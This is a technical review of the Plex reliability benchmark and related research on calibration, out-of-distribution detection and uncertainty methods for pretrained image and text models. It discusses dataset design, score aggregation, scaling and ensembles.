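The seven ImageNet variants include corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel (ImageNet-A) and neighbouring video frames. HANS consists of sentence pairs built from templates, and a model that relies on the words they share will often get the wrong answer. CivilCommentsIdentity contains comments that mention a religion, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, because a classifier may treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. The few-shot tasks use seven more image collections, with 1,880 to 8,144 training examples each. They range from bird species to satellite pictures and stained tissue.

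Coverage is uneven. Only two datasets test label uncertainty, both of them with images, and the adaptation tasks use no text at all.

### From pretraining to a test result

Every result comes from three steps, the first of which is pretraining. For images, Tran and colleagues used either ImageNet-21K, a larger public version of ImageNet, or up to 4 billion web images from JFT, Google's internal collection. For text, they used existing models that Google had pretrained on C4, which contains hundreds of gigabytes of English from the web.

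The image models, ViT-Plex, build on the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They come in three sizes, with about 22, 87 and 325 million parameters. The text models, T5-Plex, build on T5, which turns an input text into an output text. They have about 77, 250 and 880 million parameters. These sizes were modest even then, and a year later Google described an image model with 22 billion parameters.

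The second step is finetuning, which differs between the image and text versions. ViT-Plex uses a BatchEnsemble in both steps and adds a heteroscedastic last layer during finetuning. T5-Plex adds a BatchEnsemble and a Gaussian process layer, both only during finetuning. When a plain pretrained model is converted to a BatchEnsemble during finetuning, the shared weights keep their pretrained values and the short vectors that distinguish the members start with random values. To save computation, the members normally differ only in the last two blocks of the network. Tran and colleagues left out SNGP's spectral normalization because they found that the pretrained representation already placed similar inputs close together.

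In the third step, Tran and colleagues evaluate the finetuned model without further training. For example, they test a model finetuned on ImageNet on the ordinary test set, the seven shifted sets, the pictures of places and the images with several human ratings. The adaptation tasks do need extra training. For few-shot learning, they usually freeze the network and fit a logistic regression to its internal representation. For active learning, they finetune on a small random set, find the images whose two most probable classes are closest in probability, add the labels of those images and finetune again. On ImageNet, they start with 2,000 labels and add 500 per round until they reach 20,000.

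The rule against designing or tuning an uncertainty score for a particular task applies only to how the model's output is used. The model is still finetuned separately on each dataset. One exception to the rule is the Mahalanobis distance, which is used for models without finetuning. Another is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, which is used for the retina and assistant tasks.

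The other open-set tests use the largest class probability to detect new classes, and Tran and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the new ones, the plain pretrained model has an AUROC of 0.929 and Plex 0.954. Using Mahalanobis distance instead raises these figures to 0.982 and 0.984. This nearly closes the gap, so most of Plex's advantage on this test depends on the choice of score. *In or Out?* (2023) re-examined such tests for ImageNet classifiers and found a similar improvement. For one mid-sized vision transformer, the same switch cut the average false positive rate from 39.7% to 22.4%, although distance-based methods failed on some other models.

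The rule is still defensible. Mahalanobis distance compares each input with every known class, which Tran and colleagues considered too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. More importantly, tuning a detector requires examples of what it should detect, and a clinic has no scans of a disease that nobody expected. But the results only describe models used in one simple way, and an engineer who can choose the score may see smaller differences between them.

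### Two datasets for missing tests

Tran and colleagues built ImageNet ReaL-H because CIFAR-10H, the existing test of label uncertainty, had become too easy. CIFAR-10H has more than 50 human labels per image on average, but it uses the images from CIFAR-10, which their models already classified with over 99% accuracy. An earlier project, ImageNet ReaL, had collected individual ratings to correct the labels of the ImageNet test set. Tran and colleagues averaged these ratings for each image into a distribution over classes, which serves as the target for the KL divergence.

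Some images have no ratings because the earlier project first ran a set of machine-learning models over the images and did not send an image to human raters if every model agreed with its original label. Tran and colleagues give the original label a probability of 100% in these cases, as if every rater had chosen it.

That is a reasonable guess for a clear photograph of an elephant, but it infers that people would agree from the fact that models did. On such an image, the KL divergence reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the original label. A model with 90% confidence in that label gets a penalty of 0.105, whether or not a human panel would have been unanimous. If the models all had the same bias, such as always naming the same one of two similar breeds, the dataset treats the label as certain even though people might have disagreed, and a model with less confidence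 in it scores worse.

The second dataset, NaLUE, combines and relabels three collections of requests to digital assistants. It has more than 50,000 requests. For each one, the model must name the broad area of service, the domain within it and the user's intent. For a request to order dinner through Uber Eats, the correct answers are food delivery, Uber and order. There are 18 areas, 77 domains and roughly 260 intents. A separate test set, NaLUE-tail, contains requests from 28 rare intents.

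Two further sets contain requests that the assistant cannot serve. Standard out-of-scope requests share no area, domain or intent with the training data. For the near out-of-scope requests, Tran and colleagues treated a fifth of the intents in every known domain as unknown. An assistant might then have categories for bank accounts and transfers but none for a lost card. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over area, domain and intent, and a request counts as out of scope if any of these three labels is new.

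The near requests are much harder to detect. A plain pretrained T5 model has an AUROC of 0.987 on the standard requests and 0.877 on the near ones. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is sensitive to false alarms among the flagged requests, drops from 0.941 to 0.535. Each of the three names has its own probabilities, so the answer can also show which of them is uncertain. In an example from Tran and Lakshminarayanan, T5-Plex recognises the service and the domain and is uncertain only about the intent, so the assistant could ask a specific question instead of rejecting the whole request.

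### One number from 139

To compare models across the whole suite, Tran and colleagues rescale every result to run from 0 to 100, with higher always better, and take the plain average. For images the average covers 139 results and for text 54. Accuracy and AUROC need only a change to percentages. ECE enters as 100 − ECE. For log-likelihood they set the bottom of the scale at the loss of a model that gives all K classes equal probability:

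entry = 100 · (1 − NLL / ln K)

Entries can fall below this value, because a confident mistake gives a higher negative log-likelihood than an even split across the classes. On the retina scans from India, the best earlier ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 0.92. With two classes, ln K is 0.69, so the ensemble's entry would be about −33.

The treatment of calibration matters more, because even substantial improvements barely change the overall score. ECE on ordinary test images was below 2.5% for the models in the suite, so their ECE entries all lie between 97.5 and 100. Halving an ECE of 2.5% raises that entry by 1.25 points and the average of 139 entries by less than a hundredth of a point. An accuracy gain from 80% to 85% on a single dataset counts four times as much. A detector of unfamiliar classes that does no better than chance still gets 50 points, because chance is 0.5 on the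 AUROC scale. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, avoids this last problem by rescaling its scores, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes. The rescaling subtracts a low reference score, which can be the score of random guessing, and divides by the difference between a high reference score and the low one.

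The overall score also depends on how many entries of each kind the suite has. Suppose a small suite has eight accuracy entries and two calibration entries. Model X scores 90 on all ten, while Model Y scores 88 on each accuracy entry and 97 on each calibration entry. X has the higher plain average, 90 to 89.8, because accuracy has four times as many entries as calibration. If accuracy and calibration count equally, Y scores higher, 92.5 to 90.

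Something similar happens in Tran and colleagues' own results. In an appendix they compare a plain pretrained image model with a sparse mixture of experts, a network that sends each patch of an image to a few of its many subnetworks:

| Average over | Plain pretrained model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 91.13 | 90.52 |
| Uncertainty | 92.71 | 91.97 |
| Adaptation | 84.65 | 85.75 |
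| All entries | 85.99 | 86.76 |

The mixture of experts has the higher overall score although it is worse on two of the three groups. If each group had equal weight, the plain model would be slightly ahead, by 89.50 to 89.41. Adaptation must supply about four-fifths of the entries, assuming that all four rows use the same set of results, because an overall score of 85.99 is very close to the adaptation average and far from the other two. That share is plausible, since nine few-shot datasets at four sizes give 36 entries for every metric. So the image score mostly measures learning from few examples, which few readers would guess from the name "reliability score", although some of those entries do concern uncertainty.

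There are still good reasons to have one overall score. Tran and colleagues wanted to plot reliability against the computation used for a model, which is hard to do with 139 separate curves. A fixed formula also makes it harder to report only the tests on which a new method did well. And an overall score favors all-round ability, as the suite was meant to do. Tran and colleagues published the average for each group alongside the overall score, so readers can see what makes up the total.

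A plain average may even be robust, which is easy to test by removing each metric in turn and checking whether the ranking changes. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for language models that use software tools on financial tasks, averages nine metrics, six of which rely on another language model as judge. Removing any one metric hardly changed the order of the 13 models. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, never fell below 0.974.

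Other rankings are more fragile. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines two benchmarks for AI systems that make software run faster. Their official rankings of the same eight systems had a correlation of only 0.45. Rescoring one benchmark's existing outputs with the other's rule raised the correlation to 0.76, but doing the reverse lowered it to 0.24.

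### Would another formula be better?

The obvious fix is to average within each type of task first, so that a task with nine datasets counts no more than a task with two. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) does this for a set of image tasks. It averages each metric over a task's datasets, ranks the models on that metric, averages the ranks within the task, and then averages across tasks.

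Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose a finer correction, in which similar tests share their weight. Accuracy on bird species with 10 examples per class is nearly the same test as accuracy with 25, so together the two should count for little more than one. Adding a twentieth variant of a test would then barely change the outcome. However, benchmark designers have to decide how similar any two tests are, and those decisions determine the weights.

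Ranks solve the problem of scale. Halving a small ECE can move a model from last place to first, so calibration would noticeably affect the overall score. Tran and colleagues also use ranks to compare uncertainty methods. But ranks discard the size of the differences, and when all models are nearly equal on a test, differences due to noise become differences in rank.

They also make the comparison of two models depend on a third. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied language models' results on 57 exam subjects, measured by accuracy, running time and answer length. On world history, Claude-3-Opus had a better average rank than GPT-3.5 among 15 models. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them, reversed the order of the two. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude-3-Opus down a place on running time.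 The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

A majority vote among the metrics avoids this dependence but can produce a cycle. In formal logic, two of the three metrics ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two ranked Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two ranked GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Such cycles occurred in 51 subjects. They cannot occur if the models can be placed on a line so that each metric rates one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that Gordienko and colleagues examined, this held for every subject, so a consistent ranking is sometimes available, and one can check for it in advance. The difficulty grows with the variety of the tests. *Metritocracy* (2025), on choosing small sets of representative metrics, cites a 2024 result by Zhang and Hardt that benchmarks face a trade-off between diversity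 and sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

Every formula has some such defect, so the separate results deserve more attention than the choice of formula. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), a Google paper that reused part of the suite, reports six separate figures. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the large Plex model had an ECE of 0.02, against 0.05 for the plain model of the same size. On the detection of unfamiliar scenes, both models had an AUROC of 0.83. An engineer can see from these figures, but not from an overall score, that Plex helps with the first problem and not the second.

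### Private data, familiar strangers and easy tests

Tran and colleagues released their code and the models they trained on public data, so anyone can retest those models. But the JFT dataset is not public, so researchers outside Google cannot examine it or repeat the pretraining behind many of the best image results.

This matters most for open-set recognition. The coyote is a new class for a classifier finetuned on dogs, but a collection of 4 billion web images may well contain thousands of coyotes. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) uses the term PT-OOD for images that belong to none of the finetuning classes but resemble the pretraining data. A network that already represents coyotes separately from dogs may detect them more easily than an animal absent from its pretraining data. The overlap could also hurt detection if familiar features lead to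 high confidence. In either case, a good result on classes missing only from the finetuning data is weak evidence about classes that are missing from the pretraining data too.

Developers can at least look for copies of the test images in the pretraining data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's image model CLIP, compared CLIP's pretraining data with 35 test datasets. It found no overlap for nine of them. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the highest was 21.5%, for a dataset drawn from a photo collection that had also supplied part of the pretraining data. These figures count only duplicate images. The overlap in classes is probably much larger, since the pretraining data can include many photos of coyotes without including a particular test photo of one.

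Some test images do not meet even the narrower definition of unfamiliar. The suite's only test of new classes for ImageNet models uses Places365, a collection of scenes, and a photograph of a kitchen or a street can easily show an object that ImageNet includes. *In or Out?* lists Places among the test sets that it had to clean of known classes. If one in ten of the supposedly new images showed a known class, a perfect detector that correctly treated those images as known would get an AUROC of 0.95 instead of 1.

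Other tests now barely distinguish between models. One uses CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, for the known classes and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, for the new ones. Nine of the twelve large image models have an AUROC of 0.996 on this test, two have 0.997 and one has 0.995. Even the smallest Plex model reaches 0.990. Such tests have little effect on how models compare in the overall average, because they add nearly the same amount to every score. In a ranking, however, a difference of 0.001 separates first place from the middle of the field. AUROCs on the Places365 test are lower and more spread out, between 0.77 and 0.84.

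The tests on corrupted photographs have become dated for a different reason. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models stay much better calibrated on ImageNet-C than older ones do. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the web is full of blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so most of these corruptions are now familiar to models trained on web data. It is unclear whether the newer models generalise better or have just seen similar distortions in training. Li and colleagues designed six new distortions that should be rare on the web. These were still hard for models such as GPT-4o in 2025, although the best models matched or beat the best human observers. A suite could replace ImageNet-C with tests of this kind, but its overall scores would then average different results and would not be comparable with those from 2022.

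## Does a larger or better pretrained model improve on every kind of uncertainty?

In 2022, Tran and colleagues found that the overall reliability score rose with model size, for both images and text. It also rose when they pretrained the large image model on JFT instead of the much smaller ImageNet-21K. Classical theory suggests that a larger model would instead overfit more and become overconfident. The overall score is an average of 139 results, so it can rise even if some of them stay the same or fall. Larger image models became much better at detecting new classes, but only slightly better, if at all, at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones. Larger text models became much better at this ranking on pairs of sentences but hardly better on toxic comments.

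### Three sizes of the same model

The first four rows below are for image models and the last two for text models.

| Test | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting new classes, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | 0.864 | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| Detecting new classes, ImageNet against Places365 (AUROC) | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.827 |
| Ranking right above wrong answers, ImageNet (calibration AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
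| Ranking right above wrong answers, CIFAR-10 (calibration AUROC) | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.892 |
| Ranking right above wrong answers, toxic comments (calibration AUROC) | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| Ranking right above wrong answers, sentence pairs (calibration AUROC) | 0.764 | 0.827 | 0.860 |

The small model's AUROC of 0.864 means that it misorders 13.6% of pairs of one known and one new image, while the large model misorders only 6.0%. For pairs of one right and one wrong answer on ImageNet, the same increase in size reduces the share misordered only from 13.3% to 12.3%.

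Matching figures in two of the paper's tables suggest that only the large ViT-Plex has a heteroscedastic last layer. The open-set rows above therefore use a large model without that layer, but in the other image rows the layer may account for some of the difference between the base and large models.

The drop on CIFAR-10 probably has more to do with the test than with the model. The models are over 99% accurate, so they make fewer than a hundred mistakes on the 10,000 test images. With 80 mistakes, each one can move the calibration AUROC by up to 0.0125, so four very confident mistakes could account for the whole drop. An accurate model's remaining mistakes may also be on mislabelled or ambiguous images, where high confidence in the "wrong" answer is reasonable.

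Selective prediction improved more steadily, because it also depends on accuracy. When a perfect expert handles the 0.5% of ImageNet pictures the model is least certain about, their combined AUROC rises from 0.94 to 0.96 to 0.98 as the model grows. Tran and colleagues got the same results when the expert handled up to 5%. If ten times as much expert help makes no difference, this measure mostly reflects the model's own predictions, and a clinic can learn little from it about how well the model chooses cases for review.

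Average ECE on images also fell with each increase in size. For text, size mattered less than the choice of uncertainty method, and it had no consistent effect on calibration on HANS or on the comments that mention social groups. Larger models did predict better on HANS, which means they were less easily misled by words that two sentences share. Between the small and the large version of the plain T5 model, the prediction score rose from 0.648 to 0.817 and the selective prediction score from 0.747 to 0.875.

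### More images or more suitable images?

Extra pretraining data helped more when the models trained for longer. Tran and colleagues pretrained models on either 300 million or 4 billion JFT images and measured their accuracy on ImageNet after 10 examples per class. After one million training steps, accuracy was only slightly higher with the larger dataset, at 72.7% against 72.1%. After four million, accuracy had levelled off at 73.0% with the smaller dataset and reached 74.6% with the larger one.

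Pretraining on JFT also beat pretraining on ImageNet-21K on calibration and on every kind of covariate shift tested with ImageNet. It did worse only at detecting unfamiliar scenes. On Places365, the plain large model had an AUROC of 0.828 after pretraining on JFT and 0.838 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, and the gap was similar for the BatchEnsemble version.

The size of the finetuning set had no clear effect on ViT-Plex's scores. The model scored lowest on datasets that look least like web photographs, such as satellite pictures and images of stained tissue, and on pet breeds that JFT mostly lacks. Tran and colleagues therefore suspected that the distance between pretraining and finetuning data matters more than the number of finetuning examples.

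### What pretraining loss predicts

Developers could skip most of the suite if low pretraining loss guaranteed reliability. Tran and colleagues tested this by correlating each image model's training loss on JFT with its scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line as the loss falls. They found −0.977 for the overall score, −0.973 for robustness, −0.982 for adaptation and −0.762 for uncertainty.

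The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, is 95% for the overall score and 58% for uncertainty. The overall figure adds little to the adaptation figure, because most of the entries in the overall score come from adaptation.

The uncertainty score also combines tasks that behaved very differently. Tran and colleagues compared each metric separately with the loss on held-out pretraining images, and all but ECE and calibration AUROC followed it closely. Open-set AUROC had a correlation of 0.99 with pretraining performance, a stronger correlation than selective prediction had.

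They concluded that good prediction may matter more than good uncertainty for open-set recognition. This is plausible because a network can detect a coyote as new if its representation separates coyotes from dogs, and a representation that makes such distinctions also helps to tell dog breeds apart. An accurate model is also confident about more of the known images, so fewer of them are mistaken for new ones. But a model with an excellent representation can still be overconfident or underconfident. A high open-set AUROC may therefore largely measure the quality of the representation, and it is weak evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

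These correlations are based on few models. Tran and colleagues do not say how many, but their open-set results cover 14 image models, 12 of them pretrained on JFT. Five of those 12 start from the same plain pretrained network and two from the same large BatchEnsemble, so the 12 come from about seven different pretraining runs or ensembles. Ten of the 12 are large, one is base-sized and one is small.

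With such a collection, size alone can produce a correlation this strong. Giving every large model a 0, the base model a 1 and the small model a 2, without using the loss at all, yields a correlation of −0.97 with the models' average AUROC on the five open-set tests. A larger network fits the web images better and also learns a better representation, so its loss and its AUROC improve together, whether or not a lower loss would help a network of fixed size. Separating the two explanations would require many models of the same size with different losses.

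The text results allow a rough check, because larger T5 models did not always predict better. Tran and colleagues scored both the models' predictions on requests to a digital assistant and their detection of near out-of-scope requests. The detection score is the average of the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | Score | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain T5 | Prediction | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.931 |
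| Plain T5 | Detection | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.692 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Prediction | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Detection | 0.756 | 0.766 | 0.733 |
| T5-Plex | Prediction | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.944 |
| T5-Plex | Detection | 0.689 | 0.716 | 0.781 |

As the plain model grew, its predictions and its detection of unfamiliar requests both got slightly worse. With Monte Carlo dropout, both scores peaked at the base size, and with T5-Plex both rose throughout. So within each method, detection followed prediction quality rather than the number of parameters. This did not hold between methods, because the small plain model predicted better than the small model with dropout but detected unfamiliar requests worse. The uncertainty method therefore has an effect of its own. The differences in prediction are only about a hundredth, and three sizes per method are too few for a firm conclusion.

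Loss on the finetuning data is a poor predictor of how well a model estimates uncertainty. For ImageNet, its correlation was −0.957 with robustness but 0.038 with the uncertainty score. For CIFAR-10, the correlations were −0.909 and 0.173. A developer who lowers this loss can expect better predictions on shifted images, but has no reason to expect better uncertainty estimates.

### When labels are scarce

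Pretraining should help most when a task has few labelled examples, and for accuracy it did. Across the nine few-shot datasets, larger models predicted more accurately and were better at detecting new classes. However, calibration error (ECE) was roughly the same for all sizes, methods and pretraining sets, and Tran and colleagues called few-shot calibration an unsolved problem. One likely reason is that the confidence comes from a new output layer that has seen only a handful of examples. A better representation makes the classes easier to separate, but it does not show how often the new layer will be wrong.

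Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat those pretrained on the larger JFT dataset on most few-shot measures, including accuracy, log-likelihood and open-set recognition, but not on calibration. Tran and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet-21K is more similar to the test datasets. When they finetuned on all of ImageNet, JFT did better, so the better choice of pretraining data depended on how many labels the user had.

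Some of the few-shot results also depend on freezing the network and training only a logistic regression on top. On ImageNet, training the whole network raised accuracy by two to three percentage points with five or more examples per class. With a single example per class, the logistic regression did better, probably because the full network overfitted.

Open-set recognition works even without finetuning. Tran and colleagues tried to separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images using the relative Mahalanobis distance, computed from the internal representations of pretrained models. They call this test zero-shot, although it uses labelled CIFAR-100 images to compute the centre of each class. With JFT pretraining, the AUROC was 0.678 for the small model, 0.769 for the base model and 0.821 for the large one. The large model with ImageNet-21K pretraining reached 0.915, so changing the pretraining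 data helped more than going from the base model to the large one.

Finetuning the same kind of model raises its AUROC from 0.915 to 0.959 when the relative Mahalanobis distance is the score in both cases, which halves the share of misordered pairs. The finetuned model's AUROC is only 0.934 when the score is the largest class probability, so comparing that figure with 0.915 understates the benefit of finetuning. Still, a network that had never trained on CIFAR-100 could already separate most CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, which fits the view that this test mainly measures representations.

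The benefit of active learning depended on pretraining. The suite used margin sampling, which selects images for labeling when the model's top two classes are nearly tied. With JFT pretraining, it matched the best accuracy of random selection with 37.5% fewer labels on CIFAR-10, 31.6% fewer on CIFAR-100, 35.9% fewer on ImageNet and 10.3% fewer on Places365. Without pretraining, margin sampling was no better than random selection. The experiments began with two labels per class, and a network trained only on those has little basis for identifying the most useful images to label next.

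Pretraining also raised the models' starting accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ViT-Plex started at 50–60%, compared with 20% without pretraining. The pretrained model gained ten percentage points after about 10 additional labels, while the model without pretraining needed about 200.

### 523 ImageNet classifiers

ViT-Plex comes from one team and one family of networks, so it can't show whether the effects of size hold elsewhere. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public software collections. They used the largest class probability as confidence and computed measures including calibration AUROC and ECE with 15 bins.

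Over the whole collection, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or with the number of parameters. Within a single family of networks, the correlation was usually strong, but its direction varied between families. In DLA, a family of convolutional networks, larger models had worse ECE and better calibration AUROC. In XCiT, a family of transformers, both trends were reversed. These opposite trends cancel out in the pooled data, so someone who studied only one family might mistake its trend for a general rule.

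Models that did well on one measure did not always do well on the other. Across all 523 classifiers, a higher calibration AUROC tended to go with a lower ECE, with a rank correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, but +0.76 among 28 XCiT models, where the models that ranked their answers best also tended to be the worst calibrated.

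A more accurate model can even be useless for a task with a strict accuracy requirement. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But it makes so many mistakes in its most confident answers that its accuracy never exceeds 95%, however few images it answers. ViT-B/32-SAM is over 95% accurate at every coverage below 50%. The best vision transformer in the study reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about.

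Galil and colleagues also compared their classifiers with Plex. On ImageNet, the large ViT-Plex had a calibration AUROC of 0.877, while a vision transformer with fewer parameters, pretrained only on ImageNet-21K, had 0.885. Eighteen transformers with ImageNet-21K pretraining scored higher than the large ViT-Plex, including two with 22 and 36 million parameters. The best of the 18 uses more compute than its parameter count suggests, because it cuts images into patches of 16 pixels where ViT-Plex uses 32, and so processes four times as many patches in an image of the same size. Still, ViT-Plex was pretrained on billions more images and did not come out ahead on this measure.

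Model size and the amount of data don't explain which transformers did well. Some reached a high calibration AUROC without pretraining, while others with similar designs and amounts of data did not. ViT-T/16, a "tiny" model, had the best ECE, 0.0054. Galil and colleagues examined the training settings but found no clear cause.

Of the training techniques, knowledge distillation helped most. It trains a "student" network to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher" network. When Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed in only one technique, distillation improved both ECE and calibration AUROC more than pretraining on ImageNet-21K did. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a single label, which may explain part of the benefit. It cannot be the whole explanation, because students often had better uncertainty estimates than their teachers, even when the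 teacher did badly on both measures.

In the same study, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling consistently and greatly improved calibration AUROC, whereas Rabanser and Papernot described its effect on the ranking of answers as limited. The improvement occurred mostly in underconfident models, which needed a temperature below 1, while models with a temperature above 1 tended to rank their answers worse afterwards.

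Galil and colleagues studied the same question for new classes in a companion paper, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023). Distillation helped there too, and vision transformers and OpenAI's CLIP were among the strongest detectors.

All 523 classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, so the ranking of families may have changed since.

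### Models that combine images and text

CLIP learns from pictures with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Galil and colleagues found that it was usually well calibrated for its size without ImageNet training. The best version, which had an extra output layer trained on ImageNet labels, had an ECE of 1.3%, better than 96% of the models in the study. In other versions, however, adding such a layer made calibration worse.

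Many newer vision-language models generate their answers as text, and they can be prompted to state their confidence in text too. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) examines how scale and quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, affect uncertainty when the images are degraded. Each prompt contains a question, a set of options, and a request for an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. A confidence generated this way may behave differently from a softmax probability, so the trends among the 523 classifiers may not carry over.

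Research on pure language models still distinguishes calibration from ranking. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) measures both ECE and calibration AUROC. It uses MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, partly because earlier benchmarks had become too easy. Using a harder benchmark also avoids the problem with CIFAR-10, where a few mistakes determine the score.

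### Does uncertainty transfer to new classes?

Few-shot tests give the model at least one labelled example per class. In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) asked whether a pretrained model can estimate its uncertainty on classes it has no labels for. They trained models on ImageNet and tested them on bird species, car models and products from online shops.

A model cannot name new classes without labels for them, so Kirchhof and colleagues evaluate its internal representations. An image's representation counts as correct if the other image with the most similar representation belongs to the same class. They compute R-AUROC, the probability that a random incorrect representation gets a higher uncertainty than a random correct one. For example, if the closest match to a photograph of a sparrow is a photograph of a finch, the model should give the sparrow photograph a high uncertainty.

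They tested eleven methods on two networks, a ResNet-50 and a medium-sized vision transformer. The best average R-AUROC was 0.569, where chance is 0.5. A ResNet-50 they trained on labelled images of the new classes reached 0.68, so the best method covered less than two-fifths of the distance from chance to that reference. Pretrained models had already closed the corresponding gap in representation quality, so a representation can transfer well to new classes even when its uncertainty estimate does not.

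Good uncertainty estimates on ImageNet did not predict good estimates on the new classes. Most models had an R-AUROC above 0.7 on ImageNet, but the rank correlation between the ImageNet and new-class results was only 0.09. Kirchhof and colleagues found a better predictor with a simple test that measured how often a model became less certain when they cropped an image. Its results had a rank correlation of 0.54 with those on the new classes. Developers could use this test to choose between pretrained models before they have any labels for their own task.

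The two methods with the best results estimate uncertainty directly instead of deriving it from ImageNet class probabilities. One predicts the model's own loss on each image. The other represents each image as a distribution in the network's internal space, with a wider distribution meaning higher uncertainty. Class probabilities transferred badly, perhaps because an image of a bird that matches no ImageNet class well can produce an uncertain prediction even when its representation is excellent. The ensembles also did badly, but this is not a fair test of a full deep ensemble because their members shared one network and differed only in their output layers.

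For 15 of the 22 combinations of method and network, the settings that improved uncertainty estimates, as measured by R-AUROC, tended to make the representation worse. In one case, raising R-AUROC by 0.01 lowered the share of correct nearest neighbours by 21 percentage points. The method that predicts its own loss came close to the best result on both measures, so improving one does not always require worsening the other.

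R-AUROC was closely related to label uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues compared the two on five further datasets with several human labels per image, including CIFAR-10H and pictures of pigs and turkeys. Models with a higher R-AUROC also tended to be less certain about the images on which people disagreed, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Methods that did well on R-AUROC did not necessarily do well at open-set recognition, which requires telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. R-AUROC compares unfamiliar images only with each other.

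These experiments pretrained only on ImageNet and did not systematically vary network size. They are evidence against choosing a pretrained model by its uncertainty on ImageNet, but they did not test whether JFT-scale pretraining would raise the best score above 0.569.

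## Which uncertainty methods still help a pretrained model, and on which tasks?

Ensembles and Bayesian methods became popular when researchers trained most networks from scratch. A strong pretrained model may no longer need them, because its representation already separates many new classes from the known ones. Tran and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's pretraining loss predicted its overall reliability score almost perfectly, and concluded that fitting the pretraining data well is one of the most important factors in reliability. If strong pretrained models don't need ensembles or Bayesian methods, a developer should spend the whole budget on a larger model.

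The opposing argument is that pretraining supplies the representation, while the confidence comes largely from a new final layer trained only on the finetuning data. Kirchhof and colleagues' results fit this argument, because representations transferred to new classes much better than uncertainty estimates did.

Using extra compute for a larger model usually helps more than using it for an ensemble, but uncertainty methods that add little compute still improve calibration. Which of these methods works best depends on the task, the type of network and sometimes the network's size.

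### A larger model or several smaller ones?

Tran and colleagues built deep ensembles of their small, base and large image models. Each step up in size takes about four times as much compute, so a single model uses about as much as an ensemble of four models one size smaller. The larger single model tended to beat the four smaller ones on the overall score and on ImageNet accuracy, but adding members improved the ensembles at every model size. An ensemble therefore makes most sense for a developer who already has the largest model available, or whose hardware can hold only a small model but who has time to run several in turn.

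The overall score mostly measures learning from few examples, so this comparison is weak evidence about calibration. On text, the base version of T5-Plex was better calibrated on average than the plain large model, which has about three and a half times as many parameters. On images, Plex roughly halved the average calibration error on familiar data and lowered it by about three percentage points on shifted data.

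BatchEnsemble provides some of an ensemble's benefit for little extra compute. Tran and colleagues ranked their large image models on all 139 results. Every model with an added method had a better average rank than the plain model, and Plex had the best. The ranks show consistent improvements but don't measure their size, which was small on many individual tests.

### Adding a method before or after pretraining

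Most developers download a pretrained model and can only change how they finetune it. Tran and colleagues used ImageNet to test how much performance this restriction loses. BatchEnsemble did better on all three metrics when they used it in both pretraining and finetuning than in finetuning alone. Deep ensembles behaved the same way. Gaussian process and heteroscedastic layers worked about equally well whether they were used in both stages or only in finetuning.

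This is expected, because ensemble members finetuned from one pretrained network start out almost identical, whereas a last-layer method only needs a good representation. A developer with a downloaded model can therefore get the full benefit of a new last layer but only part of the benefit of an ensemble. The text results may understate what ensembles can do, because Tran and colleagues could not repeat T5's pretraining and added every method during finetuning.

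### New classes in images and text

The following AUROCs are for large image models pretrained on JFT. The score is the largest class probability.

| Method | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers | ImageNet against Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pretrained model | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.828 |
| Gaussian process layer, finetuning only | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.824 |
| Heteroscedastic layer, finetuning only | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.827 |
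| BatchEnsemble, finetuning only | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.822 |
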